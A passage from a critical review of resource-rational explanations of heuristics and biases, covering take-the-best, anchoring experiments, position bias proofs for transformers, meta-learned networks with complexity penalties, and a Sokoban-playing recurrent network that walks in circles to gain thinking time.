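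Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every one. In the data on house prices, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression with 20 training cases and worse with 100. Ordinary regression outperformed equal weighting when both methods were given the direction of each cue, so some of regression's earlier errors came from getting directions wrong. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) combines heuristics and regression by shrinking the regression weights towards a heuristic's solution instead of zero.

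The Bayesian agent's advantage is guaranteed only if its prior matches the environment, and finding a suitable prior takes data or computation. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain carries out the intermediate calculation or approximates it with a heuristic that takes less computation. If it uses the heuristic, saving computation would again be the explanation. Small neural networks can learn take-the-best in training, but an agent with plentiful computation should behave slightly differently. With few examples, it should often make the same choices as the heuristics because it relies on a strong prior, but it should still give every cue some weight. With more examples, its choices should resemble those of the heuristics less.

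### Cues of uncertain reliability

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gives another reason why an agent with free computation might ignore cues: it may not know how reliable its evidence is. The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses whatever minimises its expected free energy. This quantity combines how well outcomes match the agent's preferences with how its beliefs change. In Bogdan's model, reading the k-th cue lowers expected free energy by

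I(k) − C(k)

The gain I(k) is how much the agent learns about the question from the cue. The cost C(k) is how far the cue shifts the agent's beliefs about the reliability of its own evidence. The agent learns less about the question from each further cue, and Bogdan proves that when the agent is uncertain enough about reliability, the cost exceeds the gain before the agent has read every cue. In simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point dropped from 30 to 5 as that uncertainty rose.

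Because this penalty has nothing to do with time or memory, Bogdan predicts that heuristics will persist however much computing power agents have, whereas resource rationality predicts that they will fade as computing power grows. But Bogdan concedes that the result no longer holds if the agent maximises expected utility instead of minimising free energy. An agent whose only goal is to answer correctly has no reason to ignore a cue that takes no resources to use, since it can give a doubtful one little weight. The proof also uses signs inconsistently. In Bogdan's formula for free energy, learning about the question and learning about reliability both raise the total, yet the theorem counts learning about the question as a gain.

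Bogdan also proves that the agent that stops early makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue outweighs all the less valid ones combined, as in the city table. But in that case an agent that weighs every cue makes those choices too, so the extra cues don't affect accuracy.

Bogdan tested the theory by counting each of a language model's written reasoning steps as a cue. Seven models answered 31 questions chosen to have no determinable answer, such as forecasts of events without precedent. When the models answered directly, they correctly replied "cannot be determined" 77% of the time. When they were told to reason first, they did so 62% to 67% of the time. Accuracy barely changed on 14 control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed in Phi-3.5. Because only "cannot be determined" counted as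 correct on the 31 questions, the experiment measured willingness to abstain. It did not test whether an agent chooses better between two options when it ignores some of the cues.

### The claim that reading in order forces biases

The argument from the form of processing is about how an agent receives information. A token in a language model draws only on earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. People listening to speech also have to interpret each word before they hear the rest. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this restriction makes some biases mathematically inevitable. They present three theorems:

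- Primacy bias, in which early information has more influence than late information, is unavoidable.
- Anchoring is unavoidable too. An irrelevant number that comes before a question will influence the answer.
- Removing order effects exactly, by averaging the model's answers over all possible orders of the input, takes a number of runs that grows as the factorial of the number of items.

If the proofs worked, more data and computation would not free a language model from primacy or anchoring. All three have gaps, however.

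For primacy, Wu and colleagues add up the attention that each position receives from itself and from later positions. Suppose a layer processes four tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. The first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, while the fourth receives 0.25.

The general proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared, and real models do not spread attention equally. In a sequence of three tokens, for example, the second might give 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, while the third gives 85% to the second, 5% to the first and 10% to itself. The second token would then receive 1.75 in total and the first only 1.15.

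The primacy theorem's result also comes mostly from its assumptions and definitions. Wu and colleagues assume that a model's output depends on the position of its input tokens. It follows almost immediately that some reordering changes some output, which is all the theorem establishes. Their definition counts any such change as primacy bias, even if the model favours the latest information. A useful language model has to respond to order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. A proof of bias would need to show that the model also responds to order when order is irrelevant.

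Other mathematical work supports the claim that different machines tend to reach the same shortcuts, but not that they must. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking favours early tokens in deep networks and common methods of encoding the distance between tokens partly offset this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add to the analysis the connections that carry each token's own information from layer to layer. They find that the combination often favours both the beginning and the end of a text over its middle.

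The anchoring proof starts from the fact that the tokens of the question attend to the earlier number (the anchor), so some information about it reaches them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the answer must contain some of this information. This does not follow, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added, or the final step that produces token probabilities can discard it. They also roughly estimate that the answer of a typical 32-layer model carries at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That is impossible in their own experiment, where each question has only two possible anchors, one high and one low, so the answer can carry at most 0.69 nats.

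### What it costs to remove order effects

Only averaging over every order requires a factorial number of runs, which is 3,628,800 for ten items. Wu and colleagues themselves show that averaging over k randomly chosen orders leaves an expected error of at most 0.5/√k in the probability of an answer. For any number of items, that bound is 5 percentage points with 100 orders and 1 point with 2,500. When a model judges which of two essays is better, there are only two orders, and averaging over both removes the order effect exactly.

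Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, avoid the averaging. Their method lets the documents in a prompt attend to one another in both directions, then assigns them new positions according to how relevant they are to one another. Wang and colleagues prove that the order of the documents no longer affects the output. For k documents with n tokens in total, the extra computation grows roughly as n · k · log k. The method works on existing models without further training. On a test in which models judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems, it raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

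Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to two-way attention, but they count it as a change of architecture. They call biased processing resource-rational because exact correction is infeasible. A resource-rational agent would also consider approximate corrections that fit within its computational limits. Since a model can process different orders in parallel, an agent with plenty of parallel computation should correct for order whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.

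### The tests on language models and people

Wu and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on 200 anchoring questions each. They placed a misleading number in one of eight positions in a passage and then asked for an estimate, such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. A curve with the anchor's influence declining exponentially by position explained 89% of the variation, compared with 74% for a straight line. The anchoring rates they list range from 38% to 51%, within the range found in other studies of language models.

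The good fit is weak evidence for the theorems. Wu and colleagues added exponential decline as an assumption, and a model could also have learned to favour early information from texts that put the important points first. All 12 models date from 2024 or before, and none is a reasoning model. A reasoning model can write out the evidence in a new order before it answers, so the original order may affect it less.

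To predict the effect in people, Wu and colleagues put the decay rate from the language models, 0.0127, into a formula together with a human working memory of four items:

d = κ · (1 − e^(−0.0127 × 4))

Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and κ is a scaling constant. The part in brackets is only 0.05, so κ must be about 7 to 11 to give the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. They set κ using earlier research on human anchoring, so the size of the prediction depends little on the language models.

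In the first of two experiments, Wu and colleagues analysed the answers of 289 people who estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. People who saw the anchor before a passage of background information gave estimates closer to it than people who saw it afterwards. Wu and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.52, which is inside the predicted range, but the averages and spreads they give imply about 0.79, which is well outside it. The order clearly mattered, though not necessarily because of anything like causal masking, because people who read the background first may already have had an answer in mind when they saw the anchor.

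The other experiment (175 people analysed) tested the role of memory. Participants made similar estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number, and early anchors had a larger advantage with the longer number (d = 0.41). The anchor's position also had a larger effect in the third of participants with the least working memory (0.61) than in the third with the most (0.24).

These results fit a resource-rational explanation of the human bias, but they give little reason to expect the same bias in machines. Causal masking applies to a transformer however much text it can hold, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that transformers lack the human working memory limit of about four items. If people favour early information because of that limit, an agent with a large memory should favour it less, and any remaining primacy bias would need a different explanation.

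## Experiments on people

Psychologists developed resource-rational analysis to explain human behaviour, so experiments on people are its most direct test. Some researchers raise or lower the penalty for using time or information and check whether behaviour shifts as predicted. Others compute the best strategy for a task and count how often people follow it. Behaviour usually shifts in the predicted direction, but people follow the best strategy much less reliably.

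### Anchoring as an early stop

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage itself. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from a number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

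*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017) explains the insufficient adjustment as a way to save time. In its model, a person:

1. takes the anchor as the current estimate;
2. considers a random change to it, up or down;
3. adopts the change if the new value is more plausible given what they know, and otherwise adopts it only some of the time (a value one third as plausible gets adopted one time in three);
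4. repeats this a set number of times and reports the result.

With enough repetitions the anchor stops mattering, and the estimate becomes a random draw from the person's beliefs, like the samples in the model of Vul and colleagues. In a simulation by Lieder, the anchor's influence had vanished after 250 adjustments. But the best number of adjustments, t⋆, is usually far smaller:

t⋆ = argmin over t of { 𝔼[cost of the error after t adjustments] + γ · t }

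"Argmin" means the value of t that makes the sum smallest, and γ is the cost of the time that one adjustment takes. Each adjustment reduces the expected error by roughly the same proportion, so later adjustments gain less. Suppose the anchor is 10 minutes off, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and each minute of error costs one point. The first adjustment gains 2 points, the fourth gains 1.02 and the fifth gains 0.82. If an adjustment costs one point, the person should stop after four and accept an error of 4.1 minutes. If it costs half a point, the person should make seven, which leaves an error of 2.1 minutes. Getting within a tenth of a minute would take 21 adjustments.

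In this model, a person settles on a number of adjustments that works well on average for that kind of question, rather than redoing the calculation at every step.

The model reproduces ten known findings about anchoring. It also accounts for the smaller adjustments that people make when they are drunk, hurried or distracted. However, the researchers fitted the typical size of an adjustment and its penalty relative to that for error separately to each experiment they simulated, so new predictions are a better test of the model.

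### Predicting when the bus leaves

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the prediction that people adjust less when they are penalised for taking time and more when they are penalised for errors. Participants saw ten examples of when a bus had left, then predicted when a passenger would depart, given the timetable and the time he reached the stop. They started each prediction with 100 points, which counted towards a small cash bonus. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither.

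The analysis covered 24 people who received no anchor and 43 who did. Before each prediction, the people in the anchor group had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time. The table shows how far people moved from their estimated starting point towards the correct answer.

| What lost points | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
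| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time and errors | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted their estimates less when time was penalized heavily and more when errors were, whether or not they were given an anchor. In most earlier experiments, paying people for accuracy had not reduced the influence of a supplied anchor, and some psychologists had concluded that people do not adjust from such anchors at all.

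The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages. Lieder and colleagues measured adjustment by how closely predictions tracked the actual departure times, which were partly random. Even the best possible forecaster would have seemed to adjust by less than 100%, because nobody can predict random delays. Careless clicking would also have looked like a small adjustment, and when participants lost points only for taking time, their best response was to click anywhere immediately.

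The supplied anchors also had a surprisingly small effect. In Lieder and colleagues' example timetable, buses run 20 minutes apart, so the high and low anchors are 20 minutes apart too. If people had started from those times and moved about 30% of the way to the answer, their predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. The actual difference was two minutes. The experiments therefore support a trade-off between time and accuracy more strongly than they support this account of how people estimate. Lieder and colleagues add that they could not tell a gradual trade-off from a switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking, because they tested only two levels of each cost.

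Lieder also tested the argument that an agent with few samples should overweight extreme outcomes. In his version, the agent should imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility lies from the average. As this predicts, the more extreme people rated an event, the more they overestimated its frequency. News coverage could produce the same pattern, since journalists report plane crashes more often than safe landings.

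### A heuristic that a computer found first

In *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017) derived a heuristic that nobody had described and then looked for it in people, whereas psychologists knew about anchoring long before anyone derived it from a theory. They used the gambling game with seven bets and a coloured ball. Each bet has a payoff for each of four colours, and the player can click to reveal any of the 28 payoffs before choosing a bet.

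The method treats one decision as a series of smaller ones. At each step, the player has beliefs about what each bet is worth and can either click, which improves those beliefs at a cost, or stop and take the bet that looks best. A reinforcement learning algorithm learned to estimate the value of each click and of stopping from 8,000 simulated games.

A simplified game shows why it can be best to stop at a good-enough payoff. Suppose that one colour is almost certain, its payoffs are equally likely to be anything up to 25 cents, and a click costs one cent. A player who has found a bet paying 10 cents has a 60% chance of beating it with the next click, by 7.5 cents on average, so the click is worth 4.5 cents. For a player who has already found 20 cents, the click is worth half a cent, which is less than it costs.

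The algorithm rediscovered take-the-best, which in this game means checking only each bet's payoff for the most likely colour. It also rediscovered the exhaustive strategy of checking all 28 payoffs. The new heuristic, SAT-TTB (satisficing take-the-best), takes the first bet that pays enough for the most likely colour.

Two hundred people played 20 games each and used SAT-TTB in about a tenth of them. As predicted, they used it more when less money was at stake: in 290 of the 2,000 games with payoffs of up to 25 cents, compared with 122 of the 2,000 with payoffs of up to $9.99. Lieder's thesis summary describes people as using it very frequently where it is the best choice, which seems overstated for a rate of around 15%.

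People also responded much less to the stakes than the algorithm did. When the stakes were higher, the algorithm checked about 20 more payoffs per game, while people checked about three more. The algorithm never used take-the-best in the high-stakes games, but people used it 23% of the time. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may value each extra dollar less as the sums grow. The payment scheme may also have contributed, since each person received the winnings from only one of the 20 games, while the algorithm treated every payoff as real.

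Clicks were free for the participants, so the researchers had to assume a cost for the attention that clicking took. They chose three cents because the algorithm then made about as many clicks as people did. The match in the average number of clicks is therefore not evidence for the theory, and Lieder and colleagues list the fitted cost as a limitation.

### Charging for information

Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, charged people for each click, so at least part of the cost was known in advance. They ran 50 versions of a similar game with 2,368 people, varying the fee, the stakes and how much more likely some outcomes were than others.

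The researchers then sorted 47,360 sequences of clicks into groups by similarity. Four of the five human groups matched strategies that a learning algorithm had found for the same games: take-the-best, checking nearly everything, SAT-TTB, and what the researchers call SAT-TTB+, in which the player goes on to check the second most likely outcome for the most promising bets. In the fifth group, people clicked on nothing and picked a bet at random, which the algorithm never did. As the fee rose from one point to eight, both people and the algorithm used SAT-TTB more often and the more thorough strategies less often.

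People earned only 57.1% as many points as the algorithm, however, and made 3.8 fewer clicks per game on average. Krueger and colleagues divide the shortfall by cause:

- Choosing the wrong strategy for the game accounts for 63%. Most of this came from gambling at random when some information was worth buying.
- Hidden costs, such as the effort of clicking and thinking about the numbers, account for 23% if people responded to them perfectly.
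- Carrying out the right strategy badly accounts for 7.2%.
- Failing to pick the best bet given what they had seen accounts for 6.8%.

These figures come from a preprint of the study, later published in a journal as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*. They limit how much of the gap a defender of human rationality can attribute to mental effort. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm's hidden penalty for mental effort so that it gathered as little information as people did, but the penalty still explained less than a quarter of the gap.

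### Planning a route

Planning gives people more ways to go wrong, because the value of looking at one place depends on what else they have seen. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues studied planning in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, using a small map on which a player takes one of six routes, each with three stops. Every stop hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely, and the player loses a point for each stop they reveal.

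Before any clicks, each route is worth zero on average. A click is equally likely to reveal a gain, which the player can collect by taking that route, or a loss, which the player can avoid. A single click therefore raises the expected score by 3.75 points, before the one point deducted for clicking. The map is small enough for a computer to work out the best strategy exactly. A player who follows it keeps exploring the most promising route and stops when further clicks would use up more points than they are expected to add. The player also settles for a lower total after seeing more of the map.

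The analysis covered 51 people, who solved 30 problems each. Their decisions about where to click or when to stop matched the best strategy 55% of the time, but achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value because another click was often nearly as good as the best one. The 86.8% was calculated as if perfect play followed each decision, so it does not show how small losses add up over a problem. People scored an average of 6.5 points, or 70% of the best strategy's 9.3.

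When people departed from the best strategy, they clicked in the wrong place in 65.5% of cases, stopped too early in 28.3%, and stopped too late in 6.3%. Some people never made the best decision, while others made it 81% of the time.

The best strategy still predicted people's behaviour better than five other models of planning. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, it scored 0.115 and the runner-up scored 0.083. The scores are low partly because several clicks are often equally good, so no model could predict which one a person would choose.

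People strongly preferred to reveal stops in the order they would visit them, although the best strategy gives no reason to reveal the first stop before the second. Callaway and colleagues suggest that imagining being further along the route may take more effort. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, that people's planning was broadly consistent with the best strategy and that no single heuristic explained it. They also found systematic departures from that strategy, which they thought might come from "additional cognitive constraints that are yet to be uncovered".

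Practice seems to bring people closer to the best trade-off. In experiments that Lieder describes, people who at first thought too little or too much learned to adjust in the right direction. This supports the theory's claim that people optimise partly by learning, and suggests that a short experiment with an unfamiliar game may underestimate what they can do.

### When people gather too much evidence

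People gathered too little information in the gambling and planning games, but in simpler tasks they often gather too much. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots, judges which way it is drifting and earns a reward for each correct answer. Waiting longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer of them. In the experiments that Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reviewed in 2014, some people came close to the waiting time that earns the most, but many waited too long. Possible reasons include a dislike of errors and difficulty judging how much time has passed.

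Each of these explanations is plausible, but a researcher can explain either result by assuming an unmeasured dislike of effort when people stop early and an unmeasured dislike of error when they stop late.

### Whether a poor fit can count against the theory

One commentator made this objection in general form in a response published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's main article on the method. A researcher who is free to keep revising the assumed limits will usually find a set that makes behaviour look rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them. The same choices could come from choosing well with a distorted sense of probability or choosing badly with a more accurate one. The commentator argued that claims about human rationality need models with every parameter fixed in advance, and that very few papers test such models.

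The same commentator doubted that anyone could establish the best strategy for a person, because the full equation depends on every environment the person and their ancestors have lived in, and nobody can write that down. But he still thought the method useful, just as measuring how quickly muscles tire helps explain why hardly anyone tries to sprint for 1,000 metres, even if the pace runners choose is not the best possible.

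Other commentators asked whether limited resources could explain belief polarisation, in which people who see evidence against a cherished belief come to hold it more firmly. Members of a doomsday cult, for example, may become more convinced after the predicted date has passed. A shortage of time or memory could explain why someone changes a belief too little, but it is harder to see how it could explain a change in the wrong direction.

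In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths argued that the method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is pointless, since a precise prediction that fails can reveal a limit nobody had noticed. It gives less support to claims about how rational people are. Lieder's thesis summary concludes that the mind is "not nearly as irrational" as research on biases might suggest. That conclusion rests partly on the anchoring simulations, in which the researchers had fitted the costs to the behaviour they were explaining.

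A proposed limit is more convincing when there is evidence for it besides the behaviour it is meant to explain. Da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto used predictions from a sampling model of choice to study two such limits, the time available to decide on a gamble and each person's processing speed. Both affected people's willingness to take risks in a similar way, as expected if time pressure and slow processing limit the same resource.

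## Small networks trained under known limits

Researchers have to estimate a person's mental limits, but they can set a neural network's limits exactly. Several groups have trained small networks on computer-generated tasks, restricted how complex the networks could become, and looked at which strategies emerged. Most of these networks were trained without any human writing or choices, so any human-like shortcuts they use cannot have been copied from people.

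### Learning how to learn

Many of these studies use meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems until it can learn a new one quickly. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biologist who has found three members of a new insect species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average lengths of species have a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, and lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2. Bayesian inference combines these facts with the measurements and predicts 13.8 centimetres, a little below the three insects' average of 14.3, because most species are smaller.

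A programmer could write out this calculation by hand. With meta-learning, the programmer instead trains a network on a large number of invented species:

1. The computer invents a species and gives the network its members' lengths one at a time.
2. The network predicts each length before receiving it.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve such predictions, and the computer invents another species.
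4. Once the predictions stop improving, the programmer fixes the weights.

The trained network can still learn about a new species. It is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one insect to the next, and these numbers come to summarise the insects so far. No method predicts better on average than Bayesian inference, so training pushes the network towards it. The network may not reach it, but Binz and colleagues report that such networks often come close.

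### A price on complexity

Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, added a limit to this kind of training. They penalised a network's description length, which is the amount of information needed to specify its weights. Training maximises

𝔼[log p(y | X, θ)] − β · KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term measures how well a network with weights θ predicts the target y from its observations X, and the second is the penalty. The distribution p covers the values each weight could have before training and is concentrated near zero, while q is the narrower distribution after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to get from p to q, and β sets the penalty per unit of information.

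As a simplification of their model, suppose p is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Setting a weight to 1, give or take 0.1, requires 3.3 bits. Setting it to 1, give or take 0.5, requires 1.2 bits, and leaving it at its starting spread requires none. When β is zero, the network can use any number of bits. When β is high, only weights that greatly improve the predictions are worth specifying, so the network computes something simple.

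Binz and Endres trained networks on ten-play games with two slot machines whose average payoffs were unknown. The player had to balance using the machine that looked better against learning more about the other. Heavily penalised networks tended to play whichever machine had the higher estimated payoff. As the penalty fell, the networks earned more and explored more like an unlimited network.

Binz and Endres then compared the networks with 44 people. The set of penalised networks explained the choices of 42 of them much better than a rule of always playing the machine with the higher estimate. Networks with weaker penalties best matched 26 people and networks with stronger penalties best matched the other 18, so differences between people might reflect different limits. The network with a penalty between these two groups was not the best match for anyone, which Binz and Endres could not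 explain. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also combines meta-learning with a resource limit, to study when and why people explore in different ways.

The limit can also be interpreted as a limit on experience. Binz and Endres show that training on N data points with penalty weight β is equivalent to Bayesian learning from N/β data points, so doubling β has the same effect as halving the data. A network that settles on a simple strategy under this penalty could represent a mind with little storage or one that has seen few examples, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone. In this formula, Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument from scarce data is equivalent to the resource-rational argument from scarce computation.

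### One cue, equal weights or a weighted sum

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, used the same kind of penalty to study take-the-best and equal weighting. In each task, a network makes ten choices, each between two options described by four numerical cues. It has to pick the option that ranks higher on a hidden scale, and it receives the right answer after each choice. The importance of the cues stays the same within a task and changes between tasks.

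The researchers trained networks in three environments. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance, but a high value could count for or against an option. In the second, high values always counted in favour, but the cues came in no particular order. In the third, the cues came in no particular order and a high value could count either way.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, showed how unequal a network's cue weights were, and so which strategy it had learned. With four cues, equal weights give 0 and a single cue with all the weight gives 0.75. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25. The table summarises the results and those of the matching experiments on people.

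| Information about the cues | Network with a penalty | Network without a penalty | Best description of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Uses one cue | Leans towards one cue at first, then often combines several | One cue (23 of 28 people) |
| Direction | Weights cues equally | Starts close to equal weights, then moves away | Equal weights (24 of 24) |
| Neither | Weighs and combines cues | Weighs and combines cues | The penalised network's weighted combination (22 of 27) |

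Because the cues are continuous numbers, the top one almost always differs between the options, so using one cue amounts to take-the-best. The pattern plausibly arises because each heuristic has a short description in the environment where it emerged. If the most important cue always comes first, a network can do fairly well by learning only whether that cue counts for or against an option. If all the cues point the same way, adding them up works reasonably well without any learning. With neither kind of information, no cue stands out in advance, so a rule that ignores some of them is likely to discard something useful.

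The network without a penalty had no resource limit, but it still leaned towards the same heuristics in the first few choices of a task, when it had little feedback to learn from. It relied on them less as feedback accumulated, so scarce data produced only a temporary preference for heuristics. The network with the penalty kept using them after it had enough data to do better.

### How closely people matched the networks

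In the experiments on people, students predicted which of two aliens would win a sports competition, in 30 tasks of ten choices each. They were right 68% of the time when they knew the order of the cues and 74% when they knew the directions. Looking at the cues was free, so people who used only one were not doing so to avoid a charge. Earlier evidence for take-the-best came mostly from experiments where getting information took money, time or memory.

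The match is weaker than the table suggests. When people were told neither the order nor the direction of the cues, many did no better than chance with four cues, so Binz and colleagues reduced the task to two. The figure of 22 out of 27 comes from that simpler version. They also compared people with an "ideal observer" that ignored the information about order or direction. A Bayesian agent that knew every cue was positive would also start with nearly equal weights, and comparing people with that agent would have been a harder test for the heuristic.

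In all three experiments, people whose choices matched a more heavily penalised network tended to respond faster. This is useful evidence because the researchers did not use response times to set the penalty. But the penalty is for storing a procedure, and a person's storage limits need not be related to how much they hurry. A model that penalised time might explain the faster responses more directly.

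### When a habit is worth overriding

An agent can also have a simple rule and a more complicated one at the same time. In Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, two networks receive the same inputs. One computes a default policy, π₀, which training keeps simple. The other computes the policy that the agent acts on, π. Training maximises

𝔼[reward] − λ · [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

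where L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the agent's choices depart from it, and λ sets the size of both penalties.

Suppose the default picks option A 90% of the time because A is ahead on the best cue, while all the cues together give B a 60% chance of being right. Switching to B 90% of the time raises the agent's chance of being right from 42% to 58%, but also moves it 1.76 nats away from the default. If a right answer scores 1, switching is worthwhile only when the penalty is below about 0.09 per nat.

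Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent on Binz and colleagues' task with ordered cues, and it used one cue to decide. When they reduced the penalty for departing from the default relative to the reward, the agent combined several cues. The default network kept favouring one cue, and its policy differed most from the agent's when the agent overrode the heuristic. Researchers have also observed that people rely less on a single cue when the payoffs make it more worthwhile to use the others.

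The penalty only stands in for the resources that thinking uses. Both networks are the same size and run at every step, so the agent saves no time or electricity by following its default. The simulation shows that one-cue choice depends on the size of the penalty, but it doesn't show that a machine would face a penalty of that size.

Simple defaults also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training on one set of tasks, such as walking to various places on a grid, the penalised agent learned related tasks faster than an agent without the penalty. Designers might therefore want to keep a simple policy even if storage and computation were unlimited. A default can still be wrong. In a version with one common and one rare destination, the agent could reach either, but with its second network switched off it went to the common one regardless of its instructions.

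### Networks too small for Bayes' theorem

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses limited networks to explain two human errors that seem to contradict each other. Sometimes people neglect base rates. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but many people would guess a figure much closer to 90%. At other times people give the evidence too little weight. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain 70% red balls or 30%, and 12 draws, each returned to the urn, give eight reds. There is a 97% chance that the urn is mostly red, so a guess of 75% is too cautious.

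A small network can both ignore base rates and underreact to evidence. Its capacity depends on its hidden units, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. With few hidden units, it cannot apply Bayes' theorem accurately to every question, so it does best by being accurate on the most common ones. If the base rates in those questions are nearly always even, ignoring them does little harm except when a question has very uneven base rates. If the evidence is usually weak, the network can learn to discount it and will then underreact to strong evidence.

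Dasgupta and colleagues tested this idea on people and could produce either error by changing the mix of questions. The direction of a bias therefore depends on the agent's experience as well as its limits. An AI system with too little capacity for a task won't necessarily show the human bias if it was trained on different questions.

### Tasks invented by a language model

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 2, a 2023 language model, to invent training tasks that would resemble everyday life more closely than random numbers do. One example was to predict whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. For choices between two options, they generated about 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions that Binz and colleagues had studied. They then trained networks on these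 tasks with no penalty for complexity.

On the tenth choice of each task, the average Gini coefficient was 0.07 when the directions were known, 0.34 when the order was known and 0.18 when neither was. Jagadish and colleagues conclude that the networks used the same heuristics as people. That is a fair conclusion for equal weighting, since 0.07 is close to zero, but doubtful for one-cue choice. Using a single cue would give 0.75, whereas 0.34 is close to the 0.33 produced by weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1. The networks gave the top cue more weight but did not ignore the rest. Equal weighting therefore does not seem to require a resource limit, though one-cue choice may.

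This method could still expose the networks to human influence. Claude supplied the training answers as facts about the invented cases, not as predictions of what people would choose. But Claude also made up the cases and the numbers, and it had learned from human writing. If people write as though more of one thing usually means more of another, Claude is likely to invent tasks that follow this pattern, and a network trained on them will learn the same pattern. In a related set of tasks with one input and one output, about 75% of the relationships Claude invented were straight lines, and most of the lines sloped upwards. People also expect upward-sloping straight lines when they extrapolate.

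Jagadish and colleagues compared those relationships with the ones in 60 real data sets and found a similar pattern, so the expectation may be accurate. For the choice tasks, they checked that the cues had the order or direction specified in their prompts. They acknowledge that the data may already reflect human limits. A more decisive test would be to train the same network on measured data and see whether its strategy changed.

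They also report that their network was the best model for 73% of people on two-cue tasks and 63% on four-cue tasks, when people knew neither order nor direction. The competing models did not include the penalised network of Binz and colleagues, so the comparison cannot show whether a resource limit would have improved the fit.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The penalised networks show that a task and a limit can be enough to produce human-like heuristics without any human example, but this does not establish that large AI systems have the same limits. A language model with billions of weights has ample room for a rule that weighs four cues. In this respect it is more like the unpenalised network, which came to rely less on heuristics within ten choices. But it also uses those weights for a vast number of other tasks, so it may have less room for each than its size suggests.

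A limit on serial steps is more relevant to large systems, because a transformer also runs a fixed number of layers for each output. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network with this kind of limit. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million weights and learned by reinforcement learning on 900,000 computer-generated levels. It runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine serial steps. It loses 0.1 points for every move and gains ten for finishing.

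Sometimes the agent walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box. This leaves the puzzle unchanged, but the network runs nine more serial steps with each move. A circle of four moves therefore adds 36 steps and loses 0.4 points. If we count only the ten points for finishing, the circle is worthwhile when it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

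Most circles begin in the first five moves of a level, before the network has a good plan. Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think that the extra computation is what makes circling useful:

- They could read the planned box movements from the network's internal numbers. On hard levels, these plans scored 51% for accuracy at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matching times in other games. They then improved 60% faster per move during circles than at other times.
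- When they held the game still for six steps at the start while the network kept running, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of still steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles.

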